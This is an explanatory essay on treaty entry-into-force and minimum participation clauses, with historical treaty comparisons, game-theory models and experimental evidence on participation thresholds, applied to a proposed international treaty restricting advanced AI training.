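# Minimum participation and entry-into-force clauses in technology treaties, and how one would work in a treaty restricting AI

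## What an entry-into-force clause does

An entry-into-force clause is the article of a treaty that sets when the treaty starts to bind the states that have consented to it. Some of these clauses name a date. Most set a condition, usually about who else has joined, such as forty states, a few particular states, or states that together own a third of the world's shipping. A clause with this kind of condition is a minimum participation clause, and the number or share it requires is the participation threshold. Until enough states join, the treaty binds no state, including those that have already ratified it.

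An entry-into-force clause can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, had 179 ratifications in July 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to run it. It is still not in force because its clause requires ratification by 44 listed states, nine of which have not ratified. The Paris Agreement on climate change, whose clause names no state, took about six months to enter into force.

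### From adoption to entry into force

Negotiators first settle a treaty's text and adopt it. By default, adoption at an international conference requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets rules for making treaties. Adoption does not oblige any state to do what the text prescribes. States adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it opened for signature in New York on 22 April 2016, according to the United Nations' formal notice to governments, *Paris Agreement, Paris, 12 December 2015, Opening for Signature* (2016).

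Signing a treaty usually indicates only an intention to join it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A government can remain a signatory indefinitely without ratifying, since treaties generally set no deadline. In November 1998 the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that capped industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but never ratified it.

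Domestic approval comes next, often by a vote in parliament, followed by ratification. People use "ratification" for both steps, but the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) warns against confusing them. A state counts towards the participation threshold when it deposits a document signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister with the treaty's depositary, not when its parliament votes. The depositary is the state or organisation that keeps the treaty and its records; the UN Secretary-General does this for more than 550 treaties. Some states deposit an "acceptance" or "approval" instead, with the same legal effect, and a state that never signed the treaty can often join in a single step by "accession". All of these count equally towards the threshold, and "ratification" is the common name for them.

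The depositary counts the ratifications. Ratifications of the Paris Agreement met the conditions on 5 October 2016, and the agreement entered into force thirty days later, on 4 November, as the Secretary-General announced in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement, Paris, 12 December 2015, Entry into Force* (2016).

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention governs this last step. A treaty enters into force how and when its text provides, or as the negotiating states separately agree. If they have settled nothing, it enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. Even a demanding clause usually makes entry into force easier than this default does. The default matters little in practice. The United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) reports that it has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation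 is so hard to achieve.

Article 24 also makes a treaty's provisions on ratification, entry into force and the depositary's work apply from the moment of adoption, which is why an entry-into-force clause can operate before the treaty is in force. States cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure that early, so they cannot rely on it to fix a badly set participation threshold. The signatories and ratifying states would have to negotiate a further agreement, as states did in 1994 for the seabed-mining part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 25 also permits states to agree to apply some or all of a treaty before it enters into force, which lawyers call provisional application.

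A state that joins a treaty after it has entered into force is bound from a later date. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that date is the day the state consents to be bound, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Most treaties do, by adding a delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. Australia deposited its ratification on 12 December 2007, according to the United Nations depositary record, and was bound from 11 March 2008 under the protocol's ninety-day rule for latecomers. A state that never ratifies a treaty, or that withdraws from it, is a non-party and has no obligations under it unless it consents to them.

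### The two American routes

In the United States, domestic approval can follow either of two routes, which differ considerably in difficulty. One is the process set out in the Constitution, under which the President makes treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the steps. The President sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee may report it to the full chamber or decline to act. If the committee does nothing, the treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next, possibly for decades. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", which needs two thirds of those present and voting, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. Despite its name, the resolution only empowers the President to ratify the treaty.

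The other route is the executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally but does not go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) distinguishes executive agreements that rest on a statute passed by both houses, on an earlier treaty, or on the President's constitutional powers alone. Most rest on a statute, and Congress has often authorised them in advance. Treaties in the narrow American sense have made up less than 7% of US international agreements since the Second World War era.

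The courts have so far declined to settle whether the Constitution lets a President choose freely between the routes. The State Department weighs eight factors in making the choice, including the preference of Congress. The choice greatly affects how likely the United States is to deposit an instrument at all, but a depositary counts the instrument toward a participation threshold the same way whichever route produced it.

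### One clause taken apart

Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol illustrates the usual parts of an entry-into-force clause. To meet its participation threshold, at least 55 parties to the parent climate convention had to ratify, and the industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A separate paragraph defines the 1990 total as the amount those countries had reported by the day the protocol was adopted, so nobody could recalculate it later. Another paragraph prevents double counting by not adding the European Union's ratification to those of its member states.

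A waiting period begins once the conditions are met. Russia deposited the ratification that completed Kyoto's two conditions on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005. The United Nations drafting handbook puts the normal range at thirty days to twelve months, because states need time to pass or activate their own laws and the depositary needs time to notify everyone. Some clauses also set an earliest date. The CTBT could not have entered into force until two years after it opened for signature, even if all 44 listed states had ratified sooner.

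The remaining part of the clause sets when the treaty takes effect for states that join later. Under the Kyoto Protocol, each of these states also waits ninety days, counted from its own deposit. Drafters often reuse the original waiting period, but they don't have to. The Law of the Sea Convention set an initial wait of twelve months and a wait of thirty days for later joiners.

### Counting states, naming them, or measuring them

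Participation thresholds come in three basic forms.

- A *count clause* requires a set number of ratifications, whichever states they come from. The High Seas Treaty, on marine life in waters outside any country's jurisdiction, required sixty.
- A *named-state clause* requires ratification by particular states, which the treaty identifies by name or by office. The CTBT lists its 44 in an annex.
- A *share clause* requires the ratifying states to hold a set share of some covered quantity, such as emissions, shipping tonnage or computing capacity. Paris required states with an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

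Drafters often combine conditions. The Paris Agreement required 55 parties as well as a share of global emissions, so a handful of large emitters could not have brought it into force alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required three governments, identified as its depositaries, and any forty other signatories. Cocoa agreements set one share for exporting countries and another for importing countries, so they cannot enter into force without both sides of the market.

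Some treaties set more unusual conditions. The charter of the University for Peace required ten states from more than one continent. A European agreement on combined road and rail freight required eight states, at least four of them joined by a continuous transport line. The constitution of the UN Industrial Development Organization required eighty ratifications, after which those states had to consult one another and notify the depositary that they agreed it should enter into force.

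The forms differ most in how they distribute the power to prevent entry into force. A state is a blocking state if the treaty cannot reach its participation threshold without it. Under a pure count clause there is normally no blocking state, because another state can replace any that refuses. Under a named-state clause, every state on the list is a blocking state. Under a share clause that requires a share *s* of the covered quantity, a state can block alone if it holds more than 1 − *s*. If the required share is 55%, for example, a state with more than 45% can block alone. A smaller holder becomes a blocking state once enough others have refused.

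### Why drafters set a threshold at all

A threshold delays a treaty that some states are already willing to obey, so it needs a justification. The most common one is that a state giving up a profitable chemical or a cheap fuel loses business to states that don't, and may get little in return if it acts alone. With a threshold, the state can ratify early without that risk, because its promise takes effect only when enough others have made the same one.

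A treaty may also need enough participation before it does any good. Rules on how ships discharge ballast water achieve little if most of the world's fleet sails under the flags of non-parties, and a treaty that sets up inspectors and a secretariat needs members who can pay for them. According to the United Nations handbook, thresholds that require a particular category of state are meant to ensure that the states with the greatest interest in the subject, the main funders and those crucial to implementation take part from the outset.

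Few governments will give up a weapon while an adversary keeps it. An arms treaty can address this with a clause that requires both to ratify before the treaty takes effect, so that both are bound on the same day.

These purposes do not all require the same clause. If the aim is to share the cost, the clause should require many states, or the main competitors, to join. If the aim is sufficient size, it should require the members to account for a set share of whatever the treaty regulates. If the aim is to address rivalry, it should name specific states, which gives each of them a veto over entry into force. The same UN handbook says that requiring particular categories of state to join normally delays entry into force.

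### Twelve treaties compared

The table groups twelve treaties by the form of their clause. Times are in completed months.

| Treaty | Participation threshold and waiting period | Opened for signature | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Count clauses** | | | | |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Art. 84) | 35 states; 30 days | 23 May 1969 | 27 Jan 1980 | 10 years 8 months |
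| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (Art. 308) | 60 states; 12 months | 10 Dec 1982 | 16 Nov 1994 | 11 years 11 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (Art. XXI) | 65 states; 180 days, and no sooner than two years after opening | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (Art. 126) | 60 states; first day of the month after 60 days | 17 July 1998 | 1 July 2002 | 3 years 11 months |
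| High Seas Treaty (Art. 68) | 60 states; 120 days | 20 Sept 2023 | 17 Jan 2026 | 2 years 3 months |
| **Named-state clauses** | | | | |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Art. IX) | UK, US and Soviet Union, plus 40 other signatories; no wait | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| CTBT (Art. XIV) | 44 listed states; 180 days, and no sooner than two years after opening | 24 Sept 1996 | Not in force | 30 years 2 months so far (December 2026) |
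| **Share clauses** | | | | |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (Art. 16) | 11 states with two thirds of 1986 consumption of the controlled substances; 1 January 1989, or 90 days if met later | 16 Sept 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol (Art. 25) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 CO₂; 90 days | 16 Mar 1998 | 16 Feb 2005 | 6 years 11 months |
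| Ballast Water Convention (Art. 18) | 30 states with 35% of world merchant tonnage; 12 months | 1 June 2004 | 8 Sept 2017 | 13 years 3 months |
| Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling (Art. 17) | 15 states with 40% of world merchant tonnage and recycling capacity equal to 3% of their own fleets; 24 months | 1 Sept 2009 | 26 June 2025 | 15 years 9 months |
| Paris Agreement (Art. 21) | 55 parties with 55% of global emissions; 30 days | 22 Apr 2016 | 4 Nov 2016 | 6 months |

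The form of the clause is a poor guide to how quickly a treaty enters into force. The fastest treaty here and the slowest to have entered into force both used share clauses. The two clauses that named states had opposite results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named three governments, all of which wanted it. The CTBT's list of 44 includes India, which objected to the clause before the General Assembly adopted the treaty, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Which states must ratify, and whether they want the treaty, probably matters more than the clause's form.

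Some of the elapsed time is also a waiting period that the treaty itself requires. The Hong Kong Convention's waiting period made up two of its nearly sixteen years. The High Seas Treaty received its sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Marine Biodiversity Treaty to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025), and then had to wait 120 days to enter into force. A treaty that few governments want will be slow to enter into force under any clause, so the last column alone cannot show what a clause caused.

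### What an AI treaty would restrict

An AI restriction treaty, which so far exists only as a proposal, would ban or cap the development of advanced AI systems. Developers train such a system by running a program over very large amounts of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A training limit caps the FLOP that a developer may use to train a model. For scale, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

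FLOP measure an amount of computing work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if training used 40% of that speed. A training limit would apply to that total, but a share clause would more naturally count the computing capacity of the chips located in each state. A draft that confused the two units would be hard to apply.

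An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off a user. This difference matters for participation because a developer in a single non-party could publish a model that the treaty forbids, and people in every other state could download it.

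## Deciding whether the treaty needs a participation threshold

Before setting a participation threshold, a drafter should ask what delaying the treaty would achieve. That depends mostly on what the willing states would do if another state refused to join. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, is one way to work this out. Two small examples with invented numbers give opposite answers.

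### Ten states that would each rather leave it to the others

Suppose that ten identical states are developing a harmful technology. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5 units of benefit, but its restraint gives every state, itself included, 1 unit. Restraint therefore leaves a state 2.5 units worse off whatever the other nine do, so no state restrains itself alone, and all ten end up with 0. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 10, lose 3.5 and end up 6.5 ahead. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and they call a state that benefits from the others' restraint without contributing a free rider.

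Suppose these states have a treaty without a participation threshold, and its members restrain whenever that benefits them as a group. With three members, each would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from restraining, so they would not restrain. With four, each would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they would. None of the four would gain by leaving, because the remaining three would stop restraining and the leaver would drop from 0.5 to 0. The six outsiders would not gain by joining either, since each gets 4 without restraining and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a fifth member.

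The largest stable treaty therefore has four members. In a treaty of five, for example, a member could raise its gain from 1.5 to 4 by leaving. With four members, the ten states gain a total of 26 out of a possible 65. Lowering the cost of restraint can even reduce the total gain. If the cost is 1.5 instead of 3.5, the stable treaty has only two members and the total falls to 17.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce. States in the model choose whether to join and how much to restrain themselves. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version of the model with ten countries that share a pollution problem. Two countries that cooperate earn 4,000 each instead of 3,800, and a third can join without losing anything. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside it, so membership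 stops at three. The treaty raises the ten countries' total from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would bring 200,000.

The size of the stable group depends on the formula used for costs and benefits. In the FAO's account, some formulas give no members, and one can give any number up to full membership. But when many countries share the problem, membership is wide only where cooperation would gain them little. Barrett also modelled the treaty as a repeated game in which states can renegotiate any punishment, and reached the same pessimistic conclusion for problems that many countries share.

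The treaty of four works only if its members would stop restraining when their number fell to three. Many treaties instead fix the obligation in the text, so it stays the same however many states join. Without a threshold, a state that ratified such a treaty would lose 2.5 whatever the others did, so no state would ratify. A drafter who wants a fixed obligation therefore needs a threshold of at least four in this example, and a higher one might do better.

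### Making every state decisive

Suppose the treaty binds nobody until all ten states ratify. If a state ratifies along with the other nine, it gets 6.5. If it refuses, the treaty fails and it gets 0. It can no longer free ride, because the treaty doesn't restrain the other nine unless it ratifies. Each of the ten is now a *decisive state*, meaning one whose ratification determines whether the treaty enters into force, given what the others do.

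A state can become decisive without being a blocking state at the outset. If seven of ten states must ratify, no single state can block the treaty at first, but once six have ratified and three have ruled it out, the remaining state decides whether the treaty enters into force.

Thresholds below ten also raise participation. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, showed for a game of the same form that either exactly the required number join or nobody does. An eighth state that joined a treaty of seven would give up 3.5 and gain 1, because the treaty would operate without it. The table gives the results for the ten-state example. Its last column shows what each remaining member would get if one refused and the rest went ahead anyway.

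| Threshold | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together | Each remaining member gets after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 65 | 5.5 |

Theory also allows an outcome in which no state joins. A state that expects the others to refuse has no reason to ratify, because doing so would change nothing. Gerber and colleagues suggest that this outcome is inherently unstable, because a state loses nothing by ratifying a treaty that never binds it. In practice, though, ratifying takes at least parliamentary time and political favours, and even a small burden deters a state that expects the treaty to fail. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, reached a similar conclusion about voluntary agreements in general. When parties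 decide whether to take part before they bargain, very small transaction costs can undo the efficient outcome.

### Would the other nine really give up?

The unanimity clause works only if states believe that one refusal would end the treaty. If nine states have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine each get 0 by giving up, but 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 by going ahead without the tenth, under a new treaty if necessary. The refuser then gets 9, which is more than the 6.5 it would have had as a member, so a state that expects the others to go ahead has good reason to refuse.

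The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, raised this objection in its Third Assessment Report (2001). A threat to do nothing unless every state joins could in principle hold a treaty together, but the panel thought that states usually would not find it credible. In the table, four is the only threshold at which the remaining members would want to carry out the threat. But a treaty of four can form without a threshold if its members can adjust their obligations. On the strictest reading of the objection, then, a threshold clause adds nothing to what these ten states would achieve without one.

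That reading may be too strict. A refuser gets 1 for every other state that restrains, so refusing beats 6.5 only if at least seven others restrain without it. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) defends the unanimity result by arguing that stable groups in problems like this are very small, so almost no cooperation would follow a refusal. In the ten-state example, the others might regroup as a treaty of four. The refuser would then get 4, less than the 6.5 it would have got by ratifying.

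Kohnz's defence seems reasonable for a treaty that has yet to attract members. It is less convincing once nine states have ratified the treaty, because they have a finished text and have won the domestic debate. They could overcome the legal obstacles to going ahead, but they would have to negotiate a further agreement, and the time this takes makes the threat slightly more credible.

The IPCC also pointed out that treaties usually end up with more parties than their minimum. The extra states joined when they were no longer decisive, so they cannot have joined out of fear that the treaty would collapse without them. This counts against both the unanimity argument and the simple free-rider model, in which those states should have stayed out.

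A drafter might write in a fallback that requires unanimity first and a lower threshold if that fails. Gerber and colleagues analysed this design and found that, under one strict rule for selecting among the possible outcomes, only the smaller group forms, because everyone knows a second chance is coming. In their laboratory experiments, groups that started from unanimity did better than that.

Harsher threats don't solve the problem, because the states that carry out a punishment are usually harmed by it too. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes from this that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains, since deterring free riders then takes large punishments, which are the least credible.

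A threat to wait is easier to believe than a threat to give up. Each of the nine states loses 5.5 for every year of waiting and would gain 1 a year from the tenth state's restraint. If a year's delay would bring the tenth state in for good, the nine would make up the loss after five and a half years of full membership, ignoring any preference for earlier gains. If the tenth state would never join, they would never make it up.

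*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models a treaty that has no participation threshold but in which states can credibly threaten to wait for a holdout. States cut emissions and also invest in clean technology, but the treaty regulates only emissions. A state with plenty of clean technology will face demands for deeper cuts at the next negotiation, so states invest less when one is near. If a state that was expected to join stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to join later. Investment then falls, which hurts the state that stayed out as well. Under the right conditions, this threat can hold together coalitions much larger than three states, the most that would join if the treaty also regulated investment.

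The effect has limits. Harstad describes a "discipline constraint" in his lecture notes on the model, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. If the group is too large, one absentee matters so little that the others would rather sign a long agreement without it, so their threat to wait for it isn't credible. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) extended the model to include clean technology that states can build quickly. If this technology is cheap enough, short agreements no longer do much damage, so the large group breaks up.

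### Three states that must all restrain

Now suppose that only three states can build the technology, and that restraint brings benefits only if all three refrain from building it. If they all refrain, each has a net gain of 6, after subtracting the 3.5 it loses by refraining. If even one builds it, nobody benefits, and each state that refrained loses 3.5.

If the third state now refuses to join, the other two would lose 3.5 each by going ahead without it, so they don't. Their threat to abandon the treaty is credible because abandoning it is in their own interest. The refuser then has nothing to free ride on and gets 0 instead of 6.

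All three states prefer joint restraint, but without a clause they could all stay out of the treaty, because none wants to restrain if another does not. A state that restrains gains 6 if both others do too and loses 3.5 otherwise, so restraining is worthwhile only if the chance that both others will restrain exceeds 3.5/9.5, or about 37%. If a state thinks each of the others is 60% likely to restrain, independently, the chance that both will is 36%, slightly below that threshold.

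A clause that requires all three ratifications makes it safe to ratify first, because a state gets 6 if the other two follow and loses nothing if they don't. *Reaching for the Threshold (2025)*, a study of treaty ratification, likewise treats thresholds as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. Game theorists call such a situation a coordination game, in which, as Barrett puts it, every party wants to do what the others are doing.

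The drawback is that any one of the three states can block the treaty. Suppose one state values the technology so highly that it would lose 11 by giving it up. Joint restraint brings each state a gross benefit of 9.5, so this state would be 1.5 worse off if it joined. It refuses, and the other two each miss out on a net gain of 6. Even a state that stands to gain can hold out for concessions, because the other two together would give up almost 12 to save the treaty.

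A lower threshold would not remove this power to block, because the power comes from the technology and the clause only makes it visible. With a threshold of two, the treaty could enter into force without the third state, but it would only impose losses on its two members.

In both examples, the clause makes a state's participation decisive only when the treaty enters into force. Kohnz's model, like many others, assumes that every state that ratifies then complies. In the ten-state example, a member that later cheated or withdrew would save 2.5 as long as the other nine kept complying. In the three-state example, it would gain nothing if the others noticed and stopped complying too.

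### Telling the two situations apart

To classify a real technology, a drafter can ask whether one state's absence would make the other states' own restraint less valuable or more burdensome to them. Even a very large state's absence may have neither effect. Suppose one of the ten states is so large that its restraint would be worth 5 to every state instead of 1. If it refuses, the other nine lose that benefit whether or not they go ahead, and going ahead still gains each of them 5.5, so their threat to give up is no more credible than before.

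Harm that builds up from many separate sources resembles the ten-state example. Many states can reduce their carbon dioxide emissions, and each tonne they avoid emitting helps somewhat, so a group of them can do some good without the rest.

Several features push a technology towards the three-state example:

- **Replacement.** Factories in a non-party may expand to supply what the members have stopped making. Economists call this leakage, and Barrett describes it as a main worry behind the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.
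- **Rivalry.** Between military adversaries, one-sided restraint may be worse for the state that practises it than no restraint at all.
- **Copying.** If anyone can copy a product once it exists, as with an open-weight AI model, a single non-party can undo everyone else's restraint.
- **Scarce capability.** All-or-nothing restraint is feasible only if few states have the necessary skills, materials or equipment. If each state is 90% likely to be willing, three will all be willing 73% of the time, and ten only 35% of the time.

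Most technologies probably fall somewhere between the two examples, and it is possible to estimate where. If the refuser in the ten-state example replaces half of what the other nine give up, the nine still gain 1 each by going ahead. If it replaces more than about 61%, they lose by going ahead, so their threat to abandon the treaty becomes credible. Estimates of this leakage therefore help in choosing the clause, as well as in judging how much good the treaty would do.

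Other provisions can also move a treaty from one situation to the other. Barrett notes that if a treaty imposes trade sanctions on outsiders, each state may want to join once enough others have, even though the underlying problem is still a prisoners' dilemma.

Some treaties need no threshold for either reason. If each of the ten states lost 0.8 by restraining itself instead of 3.5, each would still gain 0.2 overall by doing so alone, and a threshold would only delay states that are willing to act. Harstad (2006), in *Flexible Integration?*, considered the related question of when some members of a club such as the European Union should go ahead without the rest. Letting them do so is better when the members differ greatly and their actions have little effect on one another. When the effects on others are large, letting some go ahead encourages free riding. Harstad also found that clubs insist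 on moving together too often.

The more general arrangement in Harstad's paper combines a minimum participation rule with a mandatory participation rule, under which members may have to take part whether or not they want to. A new treaty can't adopt this arrangement because it binds only the states that consent to it, though a club whose members have already accepted its authority could.

### When nobody knows who is willing

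Both examples assume that every state knows what the others stand to gain. Governments rarely know this when they settle a treaty's text, and a threshold that would be ideal for ten willing states may keep a treaty that only eight want from taking effect. In *Creating a good atmosphere*, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) simulated minimum ratification levels for a climate treaty whose benefits differed across countries. The best level was fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and having more countries could improve the treaty's prospects. According to Kohnz, however, the best level did depend on how the benefits were distributed among countries, which a drafter may know little about.

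Kohnz's model has two types of state, one for which restraint is a light burden and one for which it is a heavy burden. States choose the threshold before they know their own type. Each then learns its own type, but not the others', and decides whether to ratify. If even heavy-burden states would be better off with universal restraint than with none, unanimity is best, provided that the threat of the treaty collapsing is large enough to make them join. If heavy-burden states could never gain from the treaty, they won't join, so a unanimity clause is likely to fail. The best threshold is then the lowest one that still gives light-burden states a reason to ratify.

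One of Kohnz's examples shows why the threshold can't simply be very low. There are seven states. Restraint costs the cheap type 4 and benefits every state by 1, and each state has an even chance of being of that type. Consider a cheap-type state facing a threshold of five:

- There is a 23% chance that exactly four others ratify. The state is then decisive, and gains 5 − 4 = 1 by ratifying.
- There is an 11% chance that five or more others ratify. The treaty then enters into force anyway, and ratifying costs the state a net 3.

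The expected loss of about 0.33 exceeds the expected gain of about 0.23, so the state stays out. With a threshold of six, the state is decisive only 9% of the time, but it then gains 2, and its ratification is superfluous less than 2% of the time, so it ratifies. Six is therefore the lowest threshold at which every cheap-type state is sure to ratify. But the chance that at least six of the seven states are of the cheap type is only one in sixteen, so the best threshold of this kind still usually fails. This suggests that a clause can do little when many states have no interest in the treaty.

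These calculations assume that states decide simultaneously. In practice they ratify one at a time, and each can see how many have already done so. Kohnz found that this makes no difference when the best threshold is unanimity, because every state must ratify for the treaty to take effect. When some states would never join, deciding in turn lowers the expected total gain. An early state may hold back in the hope that later states will meet the threshold without it, and sometimes they can't.

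### Who wants which threshold

States negotiate the threshold that will apply to them. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this as a three-stage game in which states set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. In the predicted outcome, the states agree on a binding threshold and only some of them join.

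In the model, even a state that does not intend to sign may accept a threshold, because it benefits from a clause that binds other states, as long as the clause lets one state stay out. In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 4 from a treaty with four members and 9 from a treaty with nine.

Whether all ten states would choose unanimity depends on how likely each thinks it is to be the outsider. Under a threshold of nine, a state with a one-in-ten chance of being the outsider can expect 5.85 on average, so it prefers unanimity, which gives 6.5 for certain. It would prefer nine only if it thought its chance was above about 29%. Ten identical states can't all be right to think that, but one of them might be. With different numbers, all ten could prefer a partial threshold, for example if the last few states' restraint would add very little.

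*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) extends the analysis to states that differ from one another, as real states do. Requiring full participation would still be efficient in their model, but a country with enough bargaining power can secure a lower threshold that lets it free ride. A state that proposes a lower threshold may therefore be planning to stay out, or it may honestly doubt that enough states are willing to join. Its likely gains and losses from the treaty give some indication of which reason applies.

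## Checking the theory against experiments and treaty data

In theory, a participation threshold brings in just enough members, because each knows the agreement would fail if it stayed out. Economists have tested this prediction on volunteers, mostly students, who play for small sums in groups of four to ten. The results fit the prediction well when the best agreement includes everyone, but much less well when the best agreement lets some players benefit without contributing.

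### Voting on the threshold first

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put 72 people into groups of six that stayed together for twenty rounds. In each round, the players voted on how many members an agreement would need, and the most popular number became the threshold. They then had a minute to join or refuse, and could see how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided. If enough players joined, each member paid 10 units into a common project; otherwise nobody paid.

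In half of the groups, every payment raised each player's income by an average of 4.5 units. The best agreement therefore included all six players and raised their average income from 10 units to 27. These groups reached an agreement in 85% of rounds and obtained about 80% of the possible gain. Most of the shortfall came from the vote, because the groups chose a threshold of six in only 72% of rounds. When they did choose it, all six players joined 95% of the time.

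In the other half, only the first three payments brought any benefit. The best agreement had three members, who ended up with an average of 13.5 units each, while the three outsiders had 23.5. These groups reached an agreement in only 47.5% of rounds and obtained about 32% of the possible gain. (McEvoy and colleagues report 87.5% and 68.7% of maximum earnings for the two halves, but those figures include the 10 units that players keep even if no agreement forms.)

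The groups in this second half chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, and the agreement failed in 31 of those. In 18 of the failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. In another 22 rounds, all six players joined under a threshold of six, although the last three payments achieved nothing. The experiment had only twelve groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two halves is large.

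### Why players block agreements that would benefit them

A player who cared only about money would never block the three-member agreement, because joining it pays 3.5 units more than letting it fail. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to inequality aversion, a dislike of ending up with less than others. The model they use multiplies the other players' average lead over a player by that player's personal weight, then subtracts the result from the player's payoff. Here three outsiders are each 10 units ahead of a member, which averages 6 across the five other players. Anyone whose weight exceeds 3.5/6, or about 0.58, would rather let the agreement fail than join it. They may still vote for a threshold of three, hoping to be one of the outsiders.

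The refusals may also have been strategic. Because the groups stayed together, a player could refuse in one round to push the others into joining in the next. A later experiment makes it less likely that this explains all the refusals. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, reshuffled their groups of ten after every round, and players still blocked about a fifth of the profitable agreements. The experiment varied the threshold and the outsiders' advantage. Amounts are in experimental dollars, worth ten US cents each.

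| Participation threshold | Member's gain at the threshold | Outsider's lead over a member | Rounds with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 | 7 | 96% |
| 3 of 10 | 3 | 15 | 75% |
| 6 of 10 | 2 | 7 | 87% |
| 6 of 10 | 3 | 15 | 62% |

Agreements failed more often when outsiders had a bigger lead, even though members gained slightly more in those versions. The researchers ran the first and last versions at one university and the middle two at another. The change of university can't explain the pattern, because each university ran one version with a small lead and one with a large lead, and agreements failed more often with the large lead at both.

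McEvoy and Stranlund had expected agreements to form more often under the higher threshold, since it leaves fewer outsiders to resent. Agreements instead formed somewhat less often, although the difference was mostly not statistically significant. McEvoy and Stranlund suggest that six players may be harder to bring together than three. A treaty drafter may therefore do more good by reducing what a state gains from staying out than by adjusting the threshold.

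### Whether a lower threshold is easier to meet

A drafter might accept a lower threshold in the hope that the treaty will at least enter into force. Gerber and colleagues tested this with 196 participants, who played ten rounds in groups of four. Each player had 20 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each of the four players. An agreement required all four players in some groups and three in others. A third set of groups tried for four first and, if that failed, for three.

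Agreements formed in 57% of rounds with a threshold of four, 44% with a threshold of three and 53% with the fallback, but these differences could be due to chance. The lower threshold required fewer players, but each player was less willing to join, and the two effects cancelled out. Average contributions did differ, at 13.6 units (68% of the possible gain) with a threshold of four, 9.3 (47%) with a threshold of three and 12.4 (62%) with the fallback. Players facing a threshold of three also tended to be less likely to join in the round after a three-member agreement had formed.

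Gerber and colleagues take the many groups that accepted a free rider as evidence that strong inequality aversion is not widespread. But their result is closer to McEvoy's than this suggests. A member of a three-player agreement gained 4 units while the outsider could finish 20 units ahead, so by the earlier calculation, players with a weight above 0.6 would refuse. Both this cut-off and the rate at which agreements formed were almost the same as in McEvoy's game. However, some of the failures may have been accidents, because Gerber's players decided simultaneously and could not see whether the agreement still needed them.

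The fallback groups provide some evidence on whether states would really abandon a treaty after one refusal. When these groups failed to reach unanimity, they formed an agreement under the lower threshold only about 30% of the time. They may have inferred from the first failure that someone intended to free ride.

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested the same threat more directly. Players in groups of four first said whether they wanted to take part in an agreement. Those who did then learned how many they were and decided whether to go ahead, and any one of them could veto it. The UN Industrial Development Organization's constitution has a similar second step.

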